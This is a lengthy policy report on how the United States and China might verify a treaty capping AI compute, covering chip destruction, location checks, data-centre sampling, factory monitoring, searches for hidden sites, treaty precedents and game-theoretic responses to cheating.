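If 10% of a batch is defective, inspectors who sample 44 items have a 99% chance of finding at least one defective item. They need to sample 459 for the same chance if only 1% is defective. These figures hold for any batch much larger than the sample.

If a tenth of the 2 million chips State B handed over did not work, it would have given up only 1.8 million working chips, and the shortfall of 0.2 million would be as large as its whole hidden stock. A few dead chips in a batch would not prove bad faith, because chips do burn out. The simplest rule would be to give State B credit only for the share that worked.

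### Borrowing the rules for missiles

The INF Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) gives a fairly good model for the next steps. The owner could remove the nuclear warhead and the guidance system before a missile reached the elimination site. Just before work began, an inspector from the other side recorded the type and number of the items, and could look inside a launch canister to confirm its contents. Each country chose its own tools, but the protocol specified the result. Workers had to cut a launcher's parts into two roughly equal pieces, away from the assembly joints, where the pieces could have been bolted back together. When they burned a rocket stage, an inspector watched continuously until the fire was out. Both sides then signed a statement of what was destroyed.

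Owners of chips could similarly remove the storage drives, which may hold model weights or customers' data, before the servers left the building. From the test onwards, somebody from the other side would have to watch the chips or keep them under seal, because otherwise the owner could swap them for broken ones on the way to the shredder. The rule about joints matters too, because an H100 module unplugs from its board and a skilled workshop could remove the chip from a damaged module. The shredder would therefore have to cut through both the silicon and the memory beside it. China is short of high-bandwidth memory, so even memory salvaged from dead chips might be worth having.

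The comparison fails for the most sensitive parts. The two governments destroyed the rockets but kept their warheads and guidance systems. A chip's secrets are in the same part that does the computing, so a government could not keep one and give up the other. This would hardly matter for an Nvidia chip, which the other side has probably taken apart already, but a government might not want foreigners to handle a chip of its own secret design.

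The protocol also covered training missiles, so that neither side could pass real ones off as dummies. If an accident destroyed a missile, the owner had to tell the other side within 48 hours. With millions of chips, a monthly list of failures would be more practical. To rule out false reports, owners would have to keep each failed chip until an inspector had matched it to its record.

### Destruction, relocation and locking compared

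**Destruction** is the most expensive of the three ways to give up a chip, because the owner loses all of its value. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that is about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, and shredding would probably add very little. Destruction is irreversible and reveals hardly anything about what the owner was doing with the chips. The machinery exists, but governments would still have to agree on how small the pieces must be. Destruction also does not stop a state from building replacements. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of developing and fielding a new missile that the treaty banned.

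**Relocation** to a monitored site lets the owner keep earning money from its chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. The *Summary* of their work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says that states could begin this almost immediately with current technology. The main costs are inspectors, cameras and, if the chips have to move, a new building with its own power supply. Inspectors would learn where the chips were and perhaps what they were doing. Storing the chips unused in a guarded warehouse would reveal much less, but they would earn nothing and lose value as better ones came out.

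A monitored site could also restrict what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between groups of chips is promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside, enough to send text to users but not to take part in a large training run. This might work because sending text takes much less communication than training. In a rough calculation, a thousand users who each read 200 bytes of text a second need a link of 200 kilobytes a second. When many groups train one model with a trillion weights, each group may have to send about 2 terabytes of corrections after every batch of data. Sending them would take nearly four months over that link, and 12 days over one ten times as fast. A large training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. However, engineers are getting better at training with less communication, which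 Scher and Thiergart count among the main difficulties for verification.

**A hardware lock** leaves the chip where it is but disables it, or limits what it can do, unless permission is given. In his talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, proposed licences that expire after a set time and called for international cooperation on licensing chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers a milder lock that would limit how many chips an owner could connect.

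The length of a licence determines how much computing a state could still do after the other stopped renewing it. Suppose 2 million H100-equivalents can run only under licences that both governments must renew. These chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day and a half, so monthly licences would leave time for about 20 such runs. Hourly licences would leave time for none, but a short network failure could then shut down every service that depended on the chips.

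Locks are also the least ready of the three. A Reuters report, reposted on SemiWiki, said that blocking unlicensed chips from starting up is more technologically complex than tracking their location. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to the chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. But most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, and a lock would have to withstand a government that had the chip in its possession and unlimited time to work on it.

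| Way of giving up a chip | Cost to the owner | Reversibility | Secrets exposed | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical destruction | The chip's full value | None, though the owner may buy or make another | Few, unless the design itself is secret | Possible now; no agreed standard |
| Relocation to a monitored site | Buildings, power and inspectors; little lost income if the chips keep running | Within hours or days, by expelling the inspectors | Location and number of chips, perhaps also their use | Possible now with inspectors and cameras |
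| Hardware lock | Fitting the lock, plus lost use while it is on | Easy with both sides' consent; otherwise as hard as breaking the lock | Few about the chip's use, but the owner has to trust the lock's designer | Not ready to withstand a state |

### Reporting where a chip is

Chips that stay in use could report their own location. In the most common proposal, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance in kilometres is

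$$d\le \frac{300\,t}{2}=150\,t.$$

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore gets the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a query. The chip is then at most 1,500 kilometres away, and probably within 1,000, because signals in glass fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there.

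A slow reply shows much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem nearer, since that would take a signal faster than light. Each millisecond the chip spends on its signature adds 150 kilometres to the limit. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. It also estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

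Location reports are reliable only if each chip's private key stays secret. If someone extracted the key from a chip, a computer near the landmark could answer for it while the chip worked in another country. MIRI says that the security of current chips is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. A smuggler with a few hundred chips may not have the skill, but a government planning a covert project could very likely find people who did. Location reports are therefore better evidence against smugglers than against a state that has signed a treaty, and inspectors would need to visit some of the chips to confirm their reported locations.

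Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring machines regularly check that the others are still there. The checks show that the machines are together without revealing where they are, so a thief would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. Inspectors could combine the two methods, using the checks to confirm that a group is intact and visiting one machine to see where the group is.

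No method of this kind can find a chip that does not respond. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that delay measurements provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. She suggests using them as a first check and, when something looks wrong, sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, particularly now that AI can generate a convincing feed.

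### What governments and manufacturers have adopted

By early December 2026 the United States was close to requiring location checks on exported chips, but the bill that would do so had not yet passed. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

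The Act would not make location reporting compulsory. Under the version in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), exporters could also comply through regular on-site audits or statements from a trusted company that it could account for all its chips. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and could keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it. The Act would not direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to hardware, so it would do little to bring about hardware locks. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before connecting.

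The American chip industry's trade association told Congress in March that the requirements were untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but it has been moving towards meeting the requirements. In late 2025 it was developing location checks as an optional software update, first for its Blackwell chips, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which by then covered more than 100,000 chips. This is a small fraction of the world's AI chips. Nvidia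 will also visit customers after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that it has not said what will happen to those that fail to comply. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracks the AI chips in its data centres for security reasons.

These measures would help the United States check a declaration more than they would help China. The Act does not apply to chips inside the United States, so it would give the United States a record of exported American chips but give China no comparable record of the much larger American stock. It also does not cover the chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, which Nvidia denies. For a treaty, Huawei's chips would also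 have to report to landmark servers that both governments trusted, and American companies would have to accept the same checks at home.

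## Inspecting data centres and factories and searching for undeclared sites

Inspectors of a compute cap would check the chips each side has declared, count new chips as factories make them, and search for undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work in much the same way. They compared eight proposals for agreements on AI and found that most of the attention goes to monitored sites rather than the search for hidden chips, even though they expect the search to fail first. As better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, declared chips stay about as easy to inspect, but a hidden site can be smaller and resemble many more ordinary buildings.

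### Sampling chips at declared sites

Suppose State B's declared 4 million H100-equivalents are simply 4 million H100s, and 1% of them are breaking a rule, for instance by training a larger model than the agreement allows. Inspectors can test a random sample, as they would with a batch of surrendered chips. If a fraction *p* of the chips is in violation, each pick misses with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* picks find at least one of them is

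$$1-(1-p)^{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-0.99^{300}\approx95\%.$$

For small violations, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection is about 3 divided by *p*. Inspectors would need 300 checks to find a violation involving 1% of the chips and 3,000 to find one involving 0.1%. The 1% violation would involve 40,000 chips, which could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. For the same chance of catching a group of only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need about 12,000 checks.

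Inspectors also have to pick chips from the whole list. Suppose State B keeps its chips in 80 data centres of 50,000 each, and all 40,000 offending chips are in one of them. Inspectors who visit three data centres at random and test 100 chips in each make 300 checks, but have only a 3 in 80 chance, or less than 4%, of visiting the right one. They would do better to draw 300 chips from the full list and have the owners send them to one place for testing.

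The formula assumes that every test is perfect. If a test detects only half the violations it is used on, inspectors need twice as many checks. But a long violation gives them several chances to find it. Monthly samples, each with a 20% chance of success, would have a 93% chance of finding a violation that lasted all year.

Sampling says nothing about chips outside the list, so State B's hidden 0.2 million have no chance of coming up in the draw.

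### Finding out what a chip has been doing

Inspectors cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather, so they need a record of its past work. The idea of sampling AI chips for such records comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). At random moments, low-level software on the chip would copy the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory and store a hash of the copy. The owner would keep the copy, along with a full record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

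Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask the owner for the training record behind each hash. They would rerun short stretches of the recorded training to check whether it could have produced the hashed weights. A genuine record would show how much compute the run used and what data went into it.

A large run uses many chips at once, and inspectors need to catch only one of them. If *N* of an owner's *C* chips take part, each chip saves *f* copies a day on average, and inspections are *T* days apart, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is

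$$p=\frac{N}{C}\left(1-e^{-fT}\right).$$

The part in brackets is the chance that a chip has saved at least one copy since the last inspection. Shavit assumes one copy every ten days and monthly inspections, which makes this chance 95%. If an owner had 10 million H100s, about as many as State A, inspectors would need the following number of inspections to have a 90% chance of catching a run.

| Compute used in the run (FLOP) | Chips to inspect each year |
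|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3, from 2020) | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 77,000 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 6,000 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 58 |

An owner would gain little by training more slowly on fewer chips, because inspectors would then have more months to find one of them. However, the guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the permitted size. A copy saved before a run reaches the limit does not prove a violation, since the owner could still have stopped in time.

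Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's calculation used a world stock equal to 30 million H100s, somewhat more than the estimate for April 2026. With the 200 million in the AI Futures Project's scenario for 2029, the same arithmetic gives about 1,500 inspectors. They might be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

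Shavit presented the scheme as a design with unsolved problems. Researchers had already found ways to fake training records that passed the existing tests. The software also could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many older chips lacked the necessary security features.

Later work has moved much of the checking off the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that the security features of current chips, or of the next generation, could withstand a determined state. They note that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in products from leading companies. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices could instead measure how much power the chips draw or read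 a sample of the data passing between chips. Engineers could fit some of these devices to existing data centres, and both governments could examine the devices' designs.

Measuring from outside is less precise. A power meter may show that a data centre did about as much work as its owner declared, but a small undeclared job could fit within the margin of error. The best network monitors would need new versions of the hardware that connects the chips.

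Harack and colleagues also plan for a future in which developers can train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

### Counting new chips at the factory

It is much easier to count chips before they leave the factory than to find them afterwards, because very few companies make the most advanced parts. Koopmanschap and Barten identify the main companies, and the table below lists them with what inspectors could record at each stage.

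| Stage | Who controls it | What inspectors could record |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, in the Netherlands | The identity, buyer and location of each machine |
| Dies | TSMC, in Taiwan, for almost all advanced chips; Chinese factories for some of Huawei's | Silicon wafers started, good dies and defective dies |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States | Memory stacks made, and where each batch went |
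| Packaging of dies and memory into chips | Mainly TSMC | Dies and memory received, chips finished, and each chip's identifier |
| Assembly into servers | Many companies in several countries | Which chips went into which servers, and who received them |

Packaging is probably the best place for the main count, since that is where the parts become a working chip. Inspectors can check that count against records from the other stages. An H100, for example, uses five stacks of memory. If a packaging plant received 5.1 million stacks and shipped 1 million H100s, it would have to account for the remaining 100,000 stacks. They might be broken or in storage, but they would be enough for another 20,000 chips.

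After packaging, every company that handled a chip would record its transfer to the next. Under Shavit's scheme, if chips or unfinished parts disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. The records would produce a directory of who owned each chip, which inspectors would use to draw their samples.

The INF Treaty provides a good precedent for watching a factory. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every lorry that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted thirteen years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. But a missile needs a large vehicle, so inspectors at the gate could ignore most of the traffic. A worker could carry a chip out in a coat pocket, and a van could carry thousands. Chip inspectors would therefore have to work inside the plant, beside the packaging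 line, where they would see far more of the company's methods.

Most of these companies are also outside the United States and China, so a deal between the two would need the consent of the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Taiwan's involvement would be especially awkward, because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and might not accept a deal that treated Taiwan's government as a party. The United States would gain most from access to China's own factories, because inspecting them would help settle the dispute over how many chips Huawei makes.

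If factory monitoring worked, a state's hidden stock could no longer grow from new production. State B could not secretly add 20,000 chips a month, and inspectors would only have to search for chips that existed before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten think factory monitoring is technically possible today, because a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build unnoticed. Secret factories could become feasible if dangerous models came to need fewer or simpler chips. But by then, a data centre big enough to break the agreement would be even easier to hide than a factory.

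### Looking for buildings nobody has declared

Cooling equipment is the best single clue visible from the air. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it usually needs cooling towers or large chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so cooling towers beside a small building are suspicious. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

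The evidence on detecting data centres is encouraging for large sites but rather thin. It rests mainly on one program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed four smaller ones. The owners were not trying to hide these sites. The program might do much worse if a state put its chips inside a steelworks, where heavy cooling is expected. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

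Electricity records could narrow the search. AI chips in constant use draw nearly the same power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Inspectors would also need electricity companies to hand over accurate records, and a government hiding chips could prevent that.

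A state can also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s and the rest of their servers need about 130 megawatts, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than that.

State B could split its hidden stock into smaller sites, but this would help only if each site became much harder to find. Suppose it has 20 sites of 10,000 chips each, and investigators have a 5% chance of finding any given site in a year. Their chance of finding at least one is then 64% by the sampling formula. If State B spreads the same chips across 200 sites and the chance of finding each falls to 0.5%, the overall chance is still 63%. It would fall to 18% if the chance for each site were 0.1%. Running 200 sites would also require more staff, deliveries and cover stories.

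Secret construction leaves traces too. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, but only under demanding conditions. Outsiders would have trouble finding the site once it was running. They would have a better chance during construction, because few companies make the pressure vessels, and ships laying power cables can be tracked. An underground site would be easier to disguise, as a mine, and easier to maintain, but it might also be easier to detect once it was running.

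Investigators can also search procurement records for chips that are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is five times State B's hidden stock. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is, and Epoch AI had traced only about 15% of the total to specific buildings. Investigators could learn more from sales of chillers, transformers and network equipment, which a secret data centre also needs.

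The workers who install the chips, repair the cooling and write the code may be the best source of information, because any of them could report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement should give employees regular private meetings with inspectors, so that a government could not easily stop them from reporting, and perhaps offer rewards for reports. They would also let some employees see what their employer had declared, because a technician can't report an omission without knowing what was declared. A government could still staff a secret site with a few people it trusted and watched closely.

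Nuclear inspectors learnt from failure that they needed to search for undeclared sites. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an early inspection system under the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite regular inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, which now relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker knows of no major failure by the strengthened system, but there have been only a few known attempts to cheat, and a successful one might still be secret.

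### Six layers, and which of them fail together

Because no single method is reliable enough, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They interviewed 18 experts and worked through ways a state might get around each layer. They describe the layers as largely independent, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | What could defeat it |
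|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips keep records of their own work | A flaw in the chip's design, or tampering |
| Network taps | A separate device reads some of the data passing between chips | Encryption, or connections that the device does not cover |
| Power meters and other sensors | The power used does not match the declared work | A violation smaller than the margin of error, or a convincing false record |
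| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the violation | A small, loyal or frightened staff |
| Interviews | Employees contradict one another or the declaration | Employees who lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking expose the project | Good counter-intelligence |

The hardware layers are partly independent. A flaw in an Nvidia chip would not stop another company's power meter from working. But both kinds of outside device need trustworthy computers to analyse their data, so a fault in those computers could weaken both. The three layers that rely on people share a more serious weakness. A state that assigned a secret project to a handful of loyal employees would reduce the chances of a whistleblower, a careless answer and a successful spy at once, though intercepted messages might still expose the project.

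Baker and colleagues list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a secret project of that kind would once have involved hundreds of people. AI systems now do a growing share of the programming and research, so a future project might need far fewer. That would weaken the three layers that depend on people.

The six layers also offer less protection against hidden sites than against misuse of declared ones, because inspectors cannot fit a power meter to a building they have not found. Against hidden chips, the hardware layers would rely either on locks that disable unlicensed chips or on custody records that begin at the factory. The locks are not ready, and many chips already in use have no such records. State B's hidden chips predate the agreement, so the search for them would depend mostly on people.

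Suppose each of those three human layers has a 30% chance of missing the hidden chips. If their failures were independent, the chance that all three missed would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. If one precaution by State B defeated all three together, the chance would be 30%. The true figure is probably between these two, but nobody has measured it.

Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk. A 99% chance of catching misuse at declared sites would do little good if a state had a 70% chance of keeping a hidden site secret. They treat satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspect buildings as useful supplements to the six layers, because a careful state could evade each of these methods. But evading them can create other risks. For example, a state that builds under water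 to avoid satellites has to involve one of the few companies that know how to do so.

### What past treaties allowed inspectors to do

Arms control treaties have usually allowed only a few inspections a year. The INF Treaty gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed 18 a year. These numbers were low partly because missiles are large and each side could watch the bases by satellite. If one in ten declared sites held a violation that a visit would reveal, 18 random visits would have had an 85% chance of finding at least one.

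Those quotas covered places on agreed lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority. No member is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, despite repeated accusations of cheating. A government that asks for an inspection has to accuse another state openly, may have to reveal how it learnt of the site and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The right may still have deterred some violations, but there is no record of how a challenge inspection works in a real dispute.

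The convention's timetable would also be too slow for chips. After the inspection team reaches the country, the state can take up to 108 hours to let it into the site. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving in the meantime, but this monitoring doesn't begin as soon as the inspection is requested. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would have about 1,250 eight-chip servers, which a fleet of lorries could remove in a day. Inspectors would then find suspicious cooling and power equipment, but no chips.

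*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (April 2026), counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The parties themselves did the checking under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties. International bodies were responsible for only 21% of all mechanisms but for 9 of the 13 that involved challenges. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same database but counted 33 treaties, found that every clause protecting satellites and similar means of observation came from a two-party treaty, as did all seven bans on concealment.

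Judging by these precedents, an agreement between the United States and China would probably use American and Chinese inspectors, forbid both sides from interfering with satellites, and perhaps give challenge inspections to an international body. However, the counts are of mechanisms that treaties provided for, so one that nobody ever used counts as much as one that inspectors used every month.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores international agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. New START scored 57 and the INF Treaty 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, although biological weapons are extremely dangerous. The researchers chose the weights behind these scores, but a gap this large would probably remain under other reasonable weights. They think politics explains the gap better than danger does. The two superpowers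 had similar weapons, fears and abilities to inspect each other. The United States has far more chips than China, so the two may find it harder to agree on equal access.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual readings from power grids or chip records should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government would have to make an accusation. This could help with the reluctance to accuse that has left the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections unused. But automatic triggers would also produce false alarms, and each one would let foreign inspectors into a site that might have legitimate secrets.

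### How inspections expose secrets

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Mark Daley points out in War on the Rocks (August 2026) that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt and how much spying a government could accept, rather than the results of technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

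In a similar dispute over chips, the number of inspections would matter considerably. Suppose that satellites and power records narrow the search to 50 suspicious buildings in State B, two of which contain hidden chips. If inspectors choose buildings at random and recognise the chips when they see them, their chance of finding at least one of the two is 12% with three inspections, 26% with seven and 64% with twenty. State A would want twenty, but State B could object that even an honest country would then have to open twenty sensitive buildings a year to its main rival.

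Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this conflict between openness and security is the main obstacle to arms control in general. If State A needs more openness to be reassured than State B can safely allow, no number of inspections will satisfy both. The two states may then keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

The problem is worst when permitted and forbidden work look alike and share a building. A missile silo has one purpose, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, which helps to explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no permanent inspectors. Data centres are easier to find than fermenters because they are large and need a lot of power, but one building may run a company's products, a scientist's experiments and a military project.

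Daley argues in War on the Rocks that better technology can make the conflict worse. AI systems that help inspectors detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computers are. A state also has to worry about what a more capable system could infer from the same data ten years later. If it releases less data to protect itself, more doubt remains, and opponents of the deal in the other country can demand more inspections.

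He concludes that inspectors should collect information in a form that separates proof of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what they take away. He calls this "filterability" and says nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile government.

Researchers on privacy-preserving verification think that much of the checking could be done without revealing the owner's secrets. In Shavit's scheme, the owner first gives inspectors only hashes of its training records. It later takes the records to a small offline group of computers that both sides trust. Programs there rerun parts of the training, test whether the run obeyed the rules and report the result. Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals could trust the same machines. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers so that the owner could not rig the test, and the owner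 would protect its secrets by controlling everything that left the room.

Inspection requires very little information to leave the site. Each "pass" or "fail" result is one bit, so a thousand results a year take up 125 bytes, while the weights of a large model may fill a terabyte. If inspectors chose the test times at random, even the schedule would reveal little about the laboratory's work. States have accepted greater exposure before. As Baker notes, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

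If engineers can build this system, it is a strong reply to Daley for declared sites. Nobody has yet shown that it can withstand a government determined to cheat, and Baker and colleagues list the trusted computers among the work still to do.

Privacy-preserving computing helps much less when inspectors want to enter an undeclared building, because there is no training record to test and the owner denies that there are any AI chips inside. Inspectors could start with something less intrusive and measure the power going in. A building that draws 200 kilowatts and has no generator cannot be running more than about 285 H100s at full load. The limit in H100-equivalents would be somewhat higher for newer chips, which do more work for each watt. Measuring power would also miss chips in storage, but it could still clear many small buildings without anyone going inside. A military base that drew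 50 megawatts for a secret purpose unrelated to AI would have to let inspectors in or remain under suspicion.

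## Responding to suspected cheating

Inspections will leave some suspicions, like the one about the military base, that nobody can confirm or dismiss. State A then has to decide whether to continue with the exchange, hold back its next batch of chips or leave the agreement. Too weak a response lets State B cheat without consequence, but overreacting to a bookkeeping error could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

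### Tit-for-tat in terms of chips

Game theorists study this choice with a repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that every month each state either surrenders the chips it promised or secretly keeps them, with these payoffs:

| | State B surrenders its chips | State B keeps its chips |
|---|---|---|
| **State A surrenders its chips** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **State A keeps its chips** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

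If both states surrender their chips, each has less compute but faces a weaker rival, and the race slows down. If both keep them, the race continues, with its expense and danger. If only one destroys some of its chips, it loses ground to its rival, which has given up nothing. Nobody has measured these payoffs for real governments, so results that depend on the exact numbers are only illustrations.

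In a single round, each state does better by keeping its chips, whatever the other does, but when rounds repeat, each can respond to what the other did before. The best-known response is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's previous move. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport suggested it, and it became famous after winning computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a survey of the field, explains that nobody can exploit the rule for long, because a cheat has to give back its extra gain before cooperation resumes. If State B cheats in March, it gets 5. State A then keeps its own chips in April, so State B gets 0 if it surrenders chips again that month. State B's total for the two months is 5, compared with 6 if it had been honest in both.

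### How quickly cheating has to come to light

In practice, State A may not learn of a breach for months. Suppose it threatens to end cooperation permanently once it discovers one. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next period relative to the present one, so that with δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next month is worth 9 today. A state receives *T* = 5 if it cheats while the other cooperates, *R* = 3 if both cooperate, *P* = 1 if neither does, and *S* = 0 if it cooperates while the other cheats.

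If State B stays honest, it gets *R* in every period. If it cheats and State A takes *k* periods to find out, it gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* from then on. Cheating does not pay if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;\frac{T(1-\delta^{k})}{1-\delta}+\frac{\delta^{k}P}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta^{k}\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With these payoffs the right-hand side is one-half. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, State A has to detect the breach within six periods. If it takes seven, State B does better by cheating, even though it knows that State A will eventually find out and never cooperate again.

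The length of a period therefore matters. A government with δ = 0.9 a year can be deterred by a rival that takes up to six years to catch it cheating. With δ = 0.9 a month, the limit is six months, and the government cares only 28% as much about next year as about today. That would be very short-sighted in most areas of policy, but leaders might think that way if they expected AI to transform the balance of power within two years.

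The delay also includes the time State A takes to act after an inspector first notices something. If inspectors need four months to find a hidden site and State A's government then debates its response for three months, the delay is seven months and the threat fails.

State B would not know in advance how long it had, and this helps State A. If inspectors have the same chance *d* of finding the breach in every period, the threat deters State B when

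$$d\ge\frac{(1-\delta)(T-R)}{\delta(R-P)}=\frac{0.1\times2}{0.9\times2}\approx11\%.$$

A breach would then last nine periods on average, but the risk of early discovery would deter State B. An 11% chance of discovery each month would still be hard to achieve for hidden sites. The search of 20 sites in the previous section had a 64% chance of success in a year, or only about 8% a month.

Slow detection can also lead an honest state to cheat. Baker points out that weak verification gives each side more reason to break the agreement first. State A might start hiding chips only because it expected State B to hide some and doubted that its own inspectors would find them in time.

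### What false alarms do

Suppose both states play strict tit-for-tat and have honestly surrendered their chips in March, but State A's analysts misread a shipment of servers and conclude that State B cheated. State A withholds its chips in April. State B surrenders its own in April, but withholds in May in response. By then State A has resumed surrendering chips, so it sees State B's move as a new breach and withholds again in June. They continue to take turns retaliating, although neither meant to cheat.

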